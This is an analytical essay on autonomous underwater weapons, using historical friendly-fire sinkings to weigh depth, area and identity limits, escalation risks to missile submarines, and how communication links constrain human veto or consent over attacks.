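At dawn, in choppy seas, the captain of Guardfish looked at the contact through the periscope four times and the executive officer looked twice. Both identified it as the same class of Japanese submarine. Guardfish then torpedoed the contact, which was actually Extractor, from 1,200 yards, killing six people.

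The officers had made the positive identification the rule required, but it was wrong. A machine following the same rule with an equally confident classifier would also have fired.

### Four contacts

Suppose a UUV's torpedo can't rise above a depth of 15 metres, and the UUV is forbidden to attack in areas marked on its map or to attack friendly or neutral submarines. The table shows how much each of these three rules would protect four contacts that the classifier has wrongly scored as enemy submarines.

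| Contact | Depth limit | Area limit | Identity ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface ship | Protects most ships | Protects it only inside an excluded area | No help, since the classifier has already taken it for an enemy submarine |
| Neutral submarine on passage | No help | Protects it if its navy announced the route and someone loaded it | Little help, especially if the enemy operates the same class |
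| Friendly submarine off its track | No help | No help, because it has left the area that protected it | Some help if a separate check uses the navy's own recordings |
| Research UUV | No help | Protects it if its operator told the navy where it would be | Little help, since it may resemble nothing in the training data |

The depth ceiling gives the most protection to surface ships, which the weapon will encounter most often. It could prevent attacks on nearly all of them, even if the classifier mistakes them for submarines.

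An identity ban is most useful for protecting friendly submarines. A navy can record its own boats at many speeds and in many seas, then build a separate check that detects only them. This check helps because it uses evidence that the main classifier may lack. But the navy can't guarantee that the check will work, because it can't arrange enough test passes by its own submarines to prove a very low error rate.

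The research UUV is perhaps the easiest of the four to forget. Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* reports that no national or international authority oversees the movement of civilian objects under water. Researchers have even unknowingly placed listening buoys in areas that navies regularly used for submarines. A naval staff that wanted to exclude every research UUV from attack would not know whom to ask. Destroying one would normally kill nobody, but its owners might be from a neutral country.

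### Depth limits and expiry dates

The Mark 24 homing torpedo of 1943 already had an exclusion rule meant to keep it away from noisy surface ships. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of wartime homing torpedoes, the designers gave it a ceiling of about 40 feet (12 metres). If the torpedo climbed above that depth, its depth control took over from the homing system.

This limit applied to the torpedo's own depth, which a pressure gauge can measure, so the designers could protect ships without giving the torpedo a way to recognise them. A limit on the target's depth would have been less reliable, because the torpedo would have had to estimate it from sound.

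The depth limit also kept the Mark 24 from attacking submarines on the surface, which gave aircrews another reason to wait for a submarine to dive. The Mark 27, a version that submarines fired at escort ships, had a maximum depth instead, which kept it from diving back towards the submarine that had launched it.

Besides relying on the ceiling, Allied aircrews avoided dropping homing torpedoes when working with surface ships that hunted submarines. Neither precaution prevented accidents in November 1943. The Royal Navy Research Archive's *A History of HMS BITER* describes how an aircraft from the British carrier Biter lost engine power and came down in the sea near a convoy. Its torpedo broke loose and hit the Norwegian tanker Gylfe, which had to return to port. Six days later, another aircraft crashed while trying to land on Biter. Its torpedo homed on the carrier's propeller and exploded,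 and a diver later found that nearly two thirds of the rudder was missing.

The rule about dropping torpedoes could not prevent these accidents because nobody had decided to drop one. The ceiling may have failed because the crashes damaged the depth controls, or because the torpedoes reached the ships before the controls took effect. Either way, a rule that needs no classifier can still fail because of the equipment it relies on.

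Later torpedoes gave crews more choice. The Mark 44, which entered service in the 1950s, had six settings for the depth at which its search began, from 50 to 900 feet, and five for the floor, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Six*. Its successor, the Mark 46, searched a cylinder 3,000 yards across, from 50 to 1,500 feet below the surface. In a mine like CAPTOR, a limit built into the torpedo still applies after the capsule releases it, when a confidence threshold no longer helps.

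The right ceiling depends on the draught of the shipping. Twelve metres was enough for most ships in 1943, but the largest tankers now draw more than 20 metres when loaded. A ceiling deep enough to protect them would also prevent attacks on a submarine at periscope depth.

A time limit needs even less equipment, only a clock. The US Navy faced mines without one in 1945, when Allied forces landed at Balikpapan in Borneo. American aircraft had earlier dropped 93 mines there that responded to a ship's sound or magnetic field, and none was set to deactivate. Some had counters that let several ships pass before the mine exploded, so a channel could seem safe when it wasn't. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts seven American minesweepers lost in the Borneo campaign, several of them to American mines.

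An expiry date limits the damage an outdated order can do, regardless of the legal duties to make mines harmless. A mine that shuts down after 30 days can't sink a ferry a year after the war, but if a ceasefire comes on day 12, it can still sink one the next day. A shorter limit reduces that risk but forces the navy to replace its expensive mines more often.

### Giving submarines their own water

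Navies rely mainly on position to protect their own submarines. A NATO or allied navy tells a submarine operating authority in advance where its boats will be and what other activities it plans. The authority looks for conflicts, then moves a submarine or asks somebody else to change plans. Hydro International compares this to air traffic control, except that controllers watch aircraft move, while submarine authorities work mostly from the plans.

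Naval staffs reserve some areas for submarines alone and forbid ships and aircraft to attack any submarine there. They keep their own submarines out of other areas, so ships and aircraft may treat every submarine there as hostile. A submarine on passage gets a safety lane or a "moving haven", a block of water that moves with it along its planned track. In areas where ships, aircraft and submarines all operate, such as the joint zone where Guardfish met Extractor, crews have to identify a target before attacking, which is riskier.

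A staff can run this system without knowing how any submarine sounds. It does have to get two positions right, though, and the weapon can measure only one of them. Let *e*₁ be the weapon's error in locating the contact, including any error in its own position, and *e*₂ the distance that a friendly submarine may have strayed from its area. To be safe, the weapon has to hold fire inside the area and within a margin *m* around it, where

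*m* ≥ *e*₁ + *e*₂.

Both errors grow while a vessel stays underwater. A current 0.2 knots stronger than assumed will carry a vessel 4.8 nautical miles off course in a day and about 34 in a week. A UUV that seldom surfaces to check its position therefore needs a margin that widens with time, and if it loses track of its position, it should assume it is inside an excluded area.

### HMS Oxley

In September 1939, Royal Navy submarines were patrolling the Obrestad line off Norway, each in its own sector, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. On the evening of the 10th, a week after Britain entered the war, the crew of HMS Triton saw a submarine low in the water, in darkness and drizzle. *HMS Oxley sunk by HMS Triton* reports that Triton's captain, Steel, told the Board of Inquiry it had occurred to him that the submarine might be Oxley, another British boat. He dismissed the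 thought because he had sent Oxley his position that day and Oxley had acknowledged it.

Steel had his signalman flash the challenge three times and saw no reply. He fired a signal grenade, counted to fifteen and launched two torpedoes. About half a minute later he saw a flickering light on the other submarine but could not read it, and then a torpedo hit. Triton's crew rescued two men, including Oxley's captain. A position check after the shot showed that Triton was four miles inside its own sector.

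Oxley's captain, Bowerman, had also believed that he was in his own sector, according to his testimony in *The Loss of HMS Oxley 1939* (Smith, 2003). At 15:00, Oxley's sound operator estimated that Triton was 7¼ miles away, and Bowerman used that estimate to work out his position. At about 19:00, a second reading put Triton only 4,900 yards (2.4 nautical miles) away. Bowerman thought this improbable and could not verify it because he had lost contact, so he kept to the earlier figure. The current, at 0.8 knots, was also stronger than he had allowed for.

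The people on Oxley's bridge apparently missed all three challenges. When they saw Triton's grenade, they fired one in reply, but it failed to burst. The officer of the watch told Bowerman that he had answered with his lamp, and the officer was starting to answer again when the torpedo struck. The board assigned none of the blame to Steel, up to 10% to Bowerman and about 90% to the officer of the watch, who had died.

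A machine in Triton's place, with permission to attack only inside its own sector, could have fired without breaking the rule. Even if it had measured its own position better than Steel did, that would have made no difference, because the important error was in Oxley's position. A no-attack strip along the boundary would have helped only if it were more than about four miles wide. Depending on the width of the sectors, strips like that might have left the submarines little water in which to attack.

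The result is worse if the machine takes Oxley's place. Bowerman believed he was about two miles inside his own sector when he was in Triton's. A machine with the same estimate could have torpedoed Triton, and its software would have classed the attack as permitted. Modern vehicles navigate better than Oxley did, but a submerged UUV may still have to calculate its position from its course, speed and an estimate of the current.

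A fixed waiting period would have had a better chance of saving the boat, since another minute or two might have been enough. The light appeared less than a minute after Triton's grenade, and Bowerman had just told his officer to repeat the reply. Steel had good reason not to wait, because an enemy submarine could have fired at his crew while he waited. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew to protect, so its owners can make it wait longer, unless the contact is about to attack somebody else.

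### USS Seawolf

On 3 October 1944, the US submarine Seawolf was near Morotai, in what is now Indonesia, carrying supplies and Army passengers to the Philippines. At 07:56 it exchanged recognition signals with another American submarine. The same day, a Japanese submarine torpedoed the US destroyer escort Shelton nearby, and ships and aircraft began searching for the attacker.

An aircraft from the carrier Midway saw a submarine diving, dropped two bombs and marked the place with dye, even though the submarine was "in a safety zone for American submarines", according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf I (SS-197)*. The destroyer escort Richard M. Rowell went there and made sonar contact. Its crew heard signals from the submarine that did not match any recognition signal they knew, and took them for an attempt to jam their sonar. Wittmer and Hinman write in *The Loss of USS Seawolf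 (SS-197)* that the signals were recorded as long dashes and dots in Rowell's report but as a continuous dash in its war diary. Rowell attacked several times with Hedgehog, and some debris and a large air bubble surfaced.

The navy asked four submarines in the area to report their positions. Three answered, but nobody heard from Seawolf again. It had 83 crew and 17 passengers aboard. The Japanese submarine that had hit Shelton returned safely to port.

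The official accounts differ on how certain the cause is. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf (SS 197)*, the loss record, says an American attack is possible but also allows for an accident or an unrecorded Japanese attack. The later history that covers Extractor says an American ship "almost certainly" sank Seawolf. The location, the silence afterwards and the lack of any matching Japanese report make that stronger conclusion reasonable.

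A machine would probably have done better if somebody had loaded the lane into it. Checking whether a point lies inside a lane is simple, and the software would have applied the rule just as strictly minutes after an attack on an American ship. The people who found the submarine had good reason to think it had just hit Shelton. That made the lane easier to disregard, but the danger of attacking a friendly submarine there was as great as ever.

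However, the crews may not have known about the lane. According to the loss record, Rowell and the aircraft had no knowledge of friendly submarines in the area. If that means the crews were never told of the lane, a machine would have lacked the same information and would have attacked. The surviving accounts do not show whether the people involved ignored the rule or did not have it, and a machine would help only if they ignored it.

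Software that enforces a no-attack area would fail with wrong data as easily as with missing data. On 12 October 1943, an American flying boat attacked a submarine near the Panama Canal the night USS Dorado was due to pass. The crew had received incorrect coordinates for the no-attack area around Dorado's track, and software given the same coordinates would also have protected the wrong area. Dorado disappeared with all 77 people aboard. An inquiry blamed the aircraft, although the crew's description of the submarine fitted a German boat better, and a German minefield is another possible cause.

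A navy can reduce this risk by making the weapon hold fire when its map is missing or too old. This rule limits how long the weapon is useful without a message from shore. Carrying the map also creates a security problem, because the map shows where the navy's own submarines may be and an enemy could recover it from a stranded UUV.

### Ballistic-missile submarines

Sinking a neutral country's patrol submarine with an autonomous weapon would cause a grave crisis between that country and the one that deployed the weapon. If the weapon sank a ballistic-missile submarine, the country that owned the submarine might see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

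Governments keep nuclear missiles at sea because an enemy can't easily destroy what it can't find. Holmboe and Seymour write in *APL's Submarine Security Program* that by the late 1960s, US officials considered the safety of these submarines critical to deterrence and set up a separate programme to investigate every physically possible way of detecting them. A rear admiral who oversaw the programme in the 1970s said, "In the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat." A government that lost a missile submarine without knowing why might reason in the same way, because it could not rule out that the enemy had learned to find the others.

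Barry Posen, an American political scientist, made the classic argument about this danger in a 1982 article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, and developed it in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. He was concerned about NATO plans to fight the Soviet navy in its northern home waters, where the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines. NATO forces hunting attack submarines there would have had trouble telling the two types apart and would probably have sunk some of each.

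Soviet leaders would then have watched their nuclear force shrink without knowing whether NATO intended it. In the confusion of war, NATO would have struggled to reassure them convincingly. Fearing they would soon be unable to retaliate, the leaders might have put other nuclear forces on alert, given local commanders more freedom to launch, or used a few nuclear weapons to stop the campaign. In this account, conventional operations could lead to nuclear war even though neither side had planned it.

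The US Navy disagreed. Admiral James Watkins, then its head, wrote in 1986 that events at sea were unlikely to cause escalation on their own. He wanted to sink Soviet missile submarines deliberately, to shift the nuclear balance and give Moscow a reason to end the war. Another reply is that a country that loses its submarines one at a time never reaches a moment when it must launch its missiles or lose them all. Launching would also bring nuclear retaliation, which is a strong reason to accept the losses.

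The dispute is now about China. Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and that pessimistic Chinese leaders might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option. Wu Riqiang argued in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022) that the risk is extremely low, because enough of China's nuclear weapons would survive accidental attacks and Beijing controls them too centrally for a local commander to fire them.

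The optimists seem right that a single mistaken sinking is unlikely to provoke an immediate nuclear response. China has more than 600 operational warheads, according to Erickson (2026) in *Statement for the Record*, evidence to a US congressional commission, and many are on land. The optimists' case is weaker for Britain, which carries all its own nuclear weapons in four submarines and usually has only one or two of them on patrol, so one mistake could destroy all the nuclear weapons it had at sea.

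Even if nobody fires a nuclear weapon, a mistaken sinking could lead the victim to raise its alert level or attack the ships it held responsible. The owner of an autonomous weapon might also struggle to explain the sinking. It could learn of the attack from the victim, and would then have to persuade a hostile government that its software had made an error, with little underwater evidence to offer.

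Better sensors and AI could make such encounters more common. Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that submarines would probably be unable to count on hiding by the 2050s because advances in sensing would make the oceans transparent. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical, arguing in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that even with AI, a country would struggle to get the near certainty it would need for a strike meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once.

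That scepticism is less reassuring here, because an accident requires only one misclassified contact, whereas an attacker planning to disarm an enemy needs near certainty about the whole submarine force. Erickson describes a Chinese network of seabed sensors, surveillance ships, gliders and large UUVs that is densest near China and much thinner in distant waters. More machines in waters where missile submarines operate mean more chances for an accident, even if those submarines remain hard to find overall.

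### Excluding whole areas

A weapon could apply the ban on attacking missile submarines through its classifier or through a map. The classifier's accuracy would be very hard to verify. Suppose that sinking a missile submarine would be 100,000 times as bad as letting an enemy attack submarine go. An attack would then make sense only if the chance that the contact was a missile submarine was below about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, verifying this would take about 300,000 cleared contacts without an error. No navy will ever have that many, and it may have few or no good recordings of the newest missile submarines. Erickson suggests that China's next attack submarine and its next missile submarine could both be about as quiet as the same improved Russian class, so loudness alone would not distinguish them.

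A navy could use a map to forbid its autonomous weapons to attack in the protected waters where a country keeps its missile submarines and on the approaches to their ports. This rule needs no recordings. It works best against countries that keep these submarines near home, as Russia does, and longer-range missiles make this easier for China. Erickson cites a Pentagon estimate that China's newest submarine missile can fly roughly 10,000 km, far enough to reach much of the continental United States from suitable patrol areas. The map would become less reliable if China's next missile submarine began patrolling the open ocean, which Erickson thinks it might be able to do.

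American, British and French missile submarines patrol the open ocean, and their governments keep the locations secret even from allies. In 2009 a British and a French submarine collided there. Hydro International attributes the collision to bad luck, how quiet both boats were, and France's absence from NATO's arrangements for keeping submarines apart. An adversary could hardly draw a useful exclusion zone around either boat when two friendly navies could not keep them from colliding.

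For submarines like these, the navy would have to list the few areas where a weapon may attack, instead of the areas where it may not. A strait that no missile submarine has reason to use would qualify, as might the water close around a convoy in wartime. The weapon would hold fire everywhere else. This is more dependable because any place that nobody thought about is off limits. A missile submarine might still pass through a permitted area, however, and the rule prevents the long, wide-ranging patrols that make armed UUVs attractive.

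Area rules of some kind therefore seem to be the only dependable way to protect missile submarines from a weapon that decides on its own what to attack. An identity check could add useful protection, but a navy shouldn't treat it as a reason to allow attacks in riskier waters.

Governments have argued about areas like these before. During the Cold War, the Soviet analyst Aleksey Arbatov proposed sanctuary zones for both superpowers' submarines, and some American arms-control advocates also saw sanctuaries as a way to keep relations stable. The Naval Submarine League's 1988 article *Zones of Peace* opposed the idea. Much of the article tries to discredit Arbatov by associating him with Soviet disinformation, but it also raises the real objection that agreed zones would restrict the US Navy's freedom to operate. In earlier talks about limiting both navies in the Indian Ocean, one proposal would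 have allowed the United States a single aircraft carrier passage a year.

An exclusion that applies only to autonomous weapons avoids most of these problems. Crewed submarines could still enter the area, and a government could adopt the rule without a treaty. The enemy would know only that no weapon would attack there by itself.

That knowledge would still help an enemy, which could shelter attack submarines in the excluded area between patrols and use fewer ships to guard them. This would be a small disadvantage to the other side if those submarines had to leave the area to do any harm, but a larger one if they could fire from inside it. Erickson reports that China has launched submarines with cruise missiles for attacking ships and targets on land. An excluded area within range of a fleet or a base would give them a safer place to fire from, so crewed forces would have to cover it.

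A navy might prefer to keep its excluded areas secret so that an enemy couldn't exploit them. But secret areas wouldn't reassure the enemy, whose leaders might still assume that any loss of a missile submarine was deliberate. The navy could partly solve this by announcing that its autonomous weapons will never attack in waters where missile submarines normally patrol, while keeping the exact boundaries and margins private. The enemy might not believe this, especially after the first unexplained loss of a submarine.

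## Reaching a weapon under water

An excluded area protects a missile submarine only if the weapon has the current map, and a threshold chosen for war is dangerous once a ceasefire begins. A short message from shore could fix both problems. The same link could let a person approve or stop individual attacks, as the human part of the proposed rule requires. Navies can send short orders to a submerged weapon, but getting useful evidence back in time is much harder.

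### Why radio barely works

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives small electric currents, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The depth at which the wave has fallen to 37% of its strength is roughly

*δ* = 250/√*f* metres

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 100 megahertz, near the FM broadcast band, *δ* is 2.5 cm. Satellite links mostly use higher frequencies still, so a submerged vehicle can't use one without putting an antenna above the surface.

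Very low frequency (VLF) radio, from 3 to 30 kilohertz, penetrates deeper. At 20 kilohertz *δ* is about 1.8 metres, so roughly one part in 80,000 of the wave's power remains at a depth of 10 metres and one part in six billion at 20 metres. Navies accept these losses because their shore stations are very powerful and the signals cross oceans. A VLF station sends at most a few hundred bits per second, which is enough for written orders.

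VLF messages travel only from shore to submarine. At 20 kilohertz the wavelength is 15 km, so an efficient transmitter needs an enormous antenna, which shore stations string between masts hundreds of metres tall. A UUV near the surface could receive an order to stop but couldn't acknowledge it. A mine moored a few hundred metres down would receive the order only if it had an antenna floating near the surface.

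Lower frequencies reach deeper but carry almost no data. Until 2004 the United States ran a 76-hertz system, for which *δ* is about 29 metres. It took minutes to send a few letters, and it served mainly to tell submarines to come up to receive a full message.

### Sound, buoys, wires and light

Sound is the usual way to reach anything deep. Seawater absorbs high-pitched sound faster than low, so long-range messages have to use low frequencies, which carry less data. Navy SBIR's *Long-Range Acoustic Communications System* (2023), a US Navy request for proposals from small companies, requested a system that could send one-way messages to submerged vehicles at up to 100 km in shallow water and 200 km in deeper water. The system had to carry 125 bytes every 12 hours, plus bursts of up to 64 bytes when needed. At about one letter per byte, the longest burst would hold roughly ten words.

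Manufacturers advertise longer ranges. On its product page, *LRAM Long Range Acoustic Messaging*, the Canadian company GeoSpectrum claims a range of up to 1,000 nautical miles in deep water and 150 in shallow water, at about 15 bits per second. It lists changes of target and orders to hold a mission among the messages the system can send.

A buoy can receive a message by radio and relay it under water by sound. Scientific American described Deep Siren, a planned system of expendable buoys that would relay satellite messages this way to submarines up to 175 miles away. A manager at Raytheon, which was developing the system, said that an urgent message might otherwise be delayed eight hours until the submarine came up.

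Wires and cables avoid most of these limits, but they tie the weapon to a place or a ship. A navy can run a cable to a minefield off its own coast but could hardly run one to a minefield off an enemy's coast. Navy SBIR's *Shallow Water Communications for Mine Warfare* (2016) describes only wireless links as useful for the minefields it covers.

Under water, light carries far more data than sound, but over far shorter distances. HigherGov's *High Speed Cross Domain Data Transfer* (2024), a listing of another navy research topic, cites a blue laser that sent 12.4 billion bits per second under water, but only in a laboratory and over a very short path. The European Space Agency's *Feasibility Study of Space to Underwater Optical Communications*, a project completed in March 2026, looked at laser links from satellites to underwater vehicles. Such a link would be valuable because it would cross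 the surface without a buoy, but clouds and murky water would interfere with it.

The figures below are approximate. The short-range sound row gives what the navy was seeking in 2016, and the long-range row uses GeoSpectrum's claims.

| Link | Range | Data rate | One-way delay | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF radio | Thousands of km, but only 10–20 m deep | Up to a few hundred bits/s | Under a second | Low, since the weapon only receives |
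| Sound, short range | 1–10 km | Hundreds of bits/s | 1–7 seconds | Anyone near the sender may hear it |
| Sound, long range | Up to 1,850 km in deep water, 280 km in shallow | About 15 bits/s | Up to 21 minutes | The sender is audible over a huge area |
| Guidance wire | Tens of km | Enough for steering and sonar data | Negligible | Very low, but the wire can break |
| Seabed cable | Hundreds of km or more | Very high | Negligible | Low once laid, but an enemy can cut it |
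| Surface buoy or mast with satellite radio | Worldwide | Thousands of bits/s or more | Seconds, after a wait of up to hours to surface | Lookouts, radar and radio receivers may find it |
| Light | Usually tens of metres | Millions to billions of bits/s | Negligible | Low outside the beam |

### How long a question and an answer take

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message from a weapon 30 km from the nearest relay takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 20. A submarine moving at 10 knots covers about 200 metres in those 40 seconds.

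Real exchanges take longer. *Undersea Networked Acoustic Communication and Navigation for Autonomous Mine-Countermeasure Systems* (Rice, 2002) describes the handshake used by Seaweb, an American network of acoustic modems. The sender transmits a request, the receiver replies with the settings that suit the state of the water, and the sender then transmits the data. Over 30 km, the data would arrive after 60 seconds instead of 20. If the answer needed its own handshake, the exchange would take two minutes, in which the submarine would move about 600 metres.

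A moored mine usually has time for that. A submarine at 10 knots takes up to 47 minutes to cross a circle the size of CAPTOR's. An armed UUV on patrol often has similar time, but one guarding a ship may not, because the submarine chooses when to fire. A torpedo already running has the least time. Even at the 28 knots the US Navy officially acknowledges, a Mk 48 covers nearly 600 metres in 40 seconds and its last kilometre in 70. A guidance wire lets an operator reach the torpedo in time, as long as the wire stays connected.

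The ten-minute countdown in the imagined strait looks generous on these figures. Suppose the UUV sends a 64-byte report at 15 bits per second to a relay 30 km away. The report takes 34 seconds to send and another 20 to reach the relay. A stop order half as long takes 37 seconds to send and arrive. Excluding time for handshakes, the officer has eight and a half minutes to read the report, find the notice about the neutral submarine and decide.

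If the report instead had to travel the longest advertised distance by sound, it would reach the officer about 11 minutes after the torpedo had left. A question and answer over that distance would take 41 minutes, and the submarine could travel nearly 13 km in that time.

### Sending enough to judge

An officer who gets a report in time may still be unable to tell whether the classifier is right. Sixty-four bytes can hold the contact's position, course and probable class, the time and the confidence score, but not a recording of the sound. The next table shows how long a weapon would need to send three kinds of evidence, ignoring travel time and errors. The recording is uncompressed, at 16,000 samples a second.

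| Evidence | Long-range sound, 15 bits/s | Short-range sound, 500 bits/s | Satellite radio, 100,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-byte report | 34 seconds | 1 second | Almost instant |
| 10-kilobyte image of the sound's frequencies | 1.5 hours | 2.7 minutes | 1 second |
| One-minute recording | 12 days | 8.5 hours | 2.6 minutes |

Compression could shorten the time in the bottom row perhaps tenfold, but it might remove the faint tones an expert would want to hear. Relays could also help. Navy SBIR's *Data Exfiltration and Communication Architecture for Cooperative, Autonomous, Underwater, Long-endurance Sensors* proposed fields of tens to hundreds of sensors, 1 to 10 nautical miles apart, that pass their data to specialised nodes. But each extra link adds delay and another possible failure, and someone has to place the relays beforehand.

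This problem is worse for evidence sent from the weapon than for orders sent to it, because a shore station, ship or large buoy can transmit with much more power than a battery-powered weapon can. The 2023 request assumed that a medium-sized UUV could spend 200 watts on transmitting and 10 watts on receiving.

With only a position and a time, the officer who has the notice about the neutral submarine can see the conflict. An officer can also use them to check the target against a friendly submarine's lane or a ceasefire line. But if the classifier has mistaken a fishing boat for a submarine, the report will contain the same mistake.

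### Controlling Excalibur from Australia

In July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, operators at a remote centre in Australia controlled Excalibur, the British UUV that has since launched a torpedo. The vehicle was in British waters, and the Royal Navy said the centre was more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home in Plymouth. The navy also said it had communicated with Excalibur "while submerged". UK Defence Journal's *Australia controls UK submarine from 10000 miles away* (2025) makes the slightly stronger claim that operators directed the vehicle while it was submerged.

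Neither account describes the communications link, which matters more than the distance. Army Recognition's *UK Excalibur Unmanned Submarine first sea trial strengthens AUKUS Maritime projection* (2025) reports that Excalibur receives updates through an acoustic link, or by satellite when it surfaces. If it stayed submerged, the commands most likely crossed the world by cable or satellite and then reached the vehicle by sound from a nearby transmitter. They could also have reached it through an antenna trailing at the surface.

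Before the 2025 trial, the Royal Navy (2024) had already announced that operators in Portugal had controlled uncrewed vessels more than 10,000 miles (16,000 km) away in Australia. A signal crosses 16,000 km of optical fibre in about 0.08 seconds, while sound takes 0.67 seconds to cross one kilometre of water. The hard part of the 2025 trial was therefore the last stretch, through the water, and the navy has published almost nothing about it.

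According to New Atlas' *Royal Navy robotic sub controlled from 10,000 miles away* (2025), Excalibur was in the waters of its own naval base during the trial. The navy could put a relay wherever it liked there, and nobody was trying to interfere. The trial makes it plausible that a distant officer could send a stop order to a submerged UUV, but it provides no evidence that the officer could receive a usable recording of a contact.

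### Five uses of a link

A navy could use a link to a weapon in five ways. They differ mainly in what the weapon does when it hears nothing.

| Use | Messages needed | What happens if the link is silent | Error this produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming in advance | One order to the weapon | The weapon stays off | Missed targets |
| Consent to each attack | A report, then approval | The weapon holds fire | Missed targets |
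| Veto within a time limit | A report, then a stop order | The weapon attacks when the time runs out | Wrongful attacks |
| Recall after launch | A stop order to a running torpedo | The torpedo carries on | Wrongful attacks |
| Switching off for good | One order to the weapon | The weapon stays armed | Wrongful attacks, possibly after the war |

An order to arm a mine in advance is the easiest to deliver, because a commander can repeat it for days before the mine needs to be armed. Arming mines by remote order also lets a navy lay them during a crisis but keep them unarmed until war begins. Once armed, a mine stays armed if no further order reaches it.

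Recalling a weapon after launch is the least dependable form of override. A torpedo released by a mine at a submarine 7.3 km away would take eight or nine minutes to arrive at 28 knots, and less at its actual, higher speed. In that time somebody has to learn of the launch, recognise the mistake and get an order to a fast, noisy torpedo that may have no wire linking it to an operator. A crew steering its own torpedo by wire has a much better chance of stopping it.

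A weapon could stay active only while it keeps receiving an order to continue, say every three days, rather than until it receives an order to stop. It would then shut down within three days if headquarters were destroyed, its receiver broke, or the navy stopped sending the order because of a ceasefire. This suits one-way links because the weapon never has to reply. However, a week of bad reception could shut down a working minefield.

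A receiver that listens all the time also needs power. At 10 watts, 90 days of listening would use 21.6 kilowatt-hours, about a third of the battery of a typical electric car. Seaweb's modems stayed in sleep mode until they received a request addressed to them. A mine would need a receiver that used similarly little power, or it would have to listen only at set hours, which would delay any urgent order sent between them.

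### What a veto is worth over a bad link

Consent and veto look like two strengths of human control, but how far apart they are depends on the link. Let *r* be the chance that the report reaches a person and the answer gets back in time. Let *v* be the chance that the person, once reached, refuses to attack a harmless contact that the classifier has flagged. The chance that the weapon attacks that contact is

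- 1 − *rv* with a veto, and
- *r*(1 − *v*) with required consent.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1 − *r*, the chance that the link fails. If the link is perfect and the person gives the same answer under either arrangement, both produce the same attacks. With no link, a weapon under a veto attacks everything its software has flagged, while a weapon that needs consent attacks nothing. The less reliable the link, the closer each arrangement comes to that outcome.

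Suppose that a person who gets the report makes the right decision nine times in ten, both about harmless contacts and about real targets. For the link, Rice reports that one Seaweb network delivered 85% of its data packets to shore over 17 days. The packets that arrived had no errors, and the rest were lost. If reports and answers each got through 85% of the time, *r* would be 0.72.

| Chance that report and answer arrive in time | Harmless contacts attacked: veto | Harmless contacts attacked: consent | Real targets attacked: veto | Real targets attacked: consent |
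|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 72% | 35% | 7% | 93% | 65% |
| 10% | 91% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the officer is asleep, busy or undecided when the countdown ends, the weapon receives no stop order, just as if the link were broken. It can't distinguish an officer's lack of objection from a lost report or a lost stop order. One remedy is to start the countdown only when headquarters acknowledges the report. The weapon then holds fire if the report is lost, but a stop order lost after the acknowledgement can still result in a wrongful attack.

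A navy could also set a higher confidence threshold for attacking when the operator has not replied, for example 0.999 instead of the 0.95 required with consent. This would allow fewer mistaken attacks than a plain veto. But the weapon is fully autonomous whenever the link is down, so ministers who approve such an arrangement should know how often that will happen.

### Remote control of minefields

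The US Navy has said publicly that it wants to control minefields from a distance. In a 2016 request for mine communications, it sought a two-way link that could turn a minefield on or off, reprogram its targeting logic and shut it down after a war. Each mine would confirm its orders and report its status. The Navy wanted simple commands to work over at least 1,000 metres, and estimated that remote shutdown could save up to $100,000 per mine, mostly in clearance costs.

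The US Navy's *Mine Development* (2019), a budget document, describes plans for remote control of two weapons. Hammerhead, listed under its programme name, would have remote control "to activate/deactivate and/or change targeting parameters". The other, the Clandestine Delivered Mine, is a seabed mine that large UUVs can lay. The navy planned to network these mines under water, give them fuzes that could arm and disarm remotely, and demonstrate remote control of prototypes in the water that year.

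Marine Technology Magazine (2023) relied on budget documents for its statement that the Clandestine Delivered Mine could communicate by sound. HigherGov's *Mine and Expeditionary Warfare Applied Research*, a summary of a navy research budget, lists remote-controlled mine technology as still under development. Meanwhile, the navy is already buying mines. HigherGov's *Maritime Mines* shows a procurement request of $179 million for 2026, up from about $5 million in 2020, with Hammerhead among the weapons covered. There is no public information on how much of the planned remote control works in the mines now on order.

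None of these plans includes human consent to each attack. In the 2019 document, Hammerhead releases its torpedo "when a target is detected", and the functions listed for the link are switching and retargeting. People are therefore more likely to control the minefield as a whole and leave individual contacts to each mine. Retargeting would still give a commander considerable power. If the software allows it, a commander could raise the threshold for attack in a crisis, remove a class of submarine from the target list or correct the base rate.

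The 55 mines in the earlier example of a barrier were 14.6 km apart, so a link that reached only about a kilometre would need many relays, or a vehicle to visit each mine. A UUV travelling at 5 km/h would take nearly a week to switch off the whole line. Hammerhead's link may reach much further, since the 1,000 metres was a minimum for mines in coastal waters.

If 15% of the confirmations failed to arrive, the navy would not know the status of about eight of the 55 mines after the first order. Repeating the order would help where noise had drowned out the signal, but not where a mine had a broken receiver and a working torpedo. The navy would have to treat every mine that had not sent a confirmation as live.

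### Being heard, jammed or deceived

A weapon that transmits by sound reveals its presence. According to Navy SBIR's *Low Probability of Detection Acoustic Communication* (2016), UUVs mostly used commercial modems, which are fairly loud and have easily recognisable signals. The navy wanted a stealthier modem and accepted the modest range and data rate in the table above in exchange.

Requiring a person's consent makes the weapon easier to detect, because it has to transmit just when it has picked up a possible submarine nearby. If 800 ships pass a mine in 90 days and its classifier mistakes 1% of them for submarines, the mine sends only eight false reports, plus a few about real submarines. But any of those submarines might hear the report and turn away or attack the mine. One-way orders to the weapon don't carry this risk, which is another reason for navies to prefer switching a minefield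 on and off to consulting a person about each contact.

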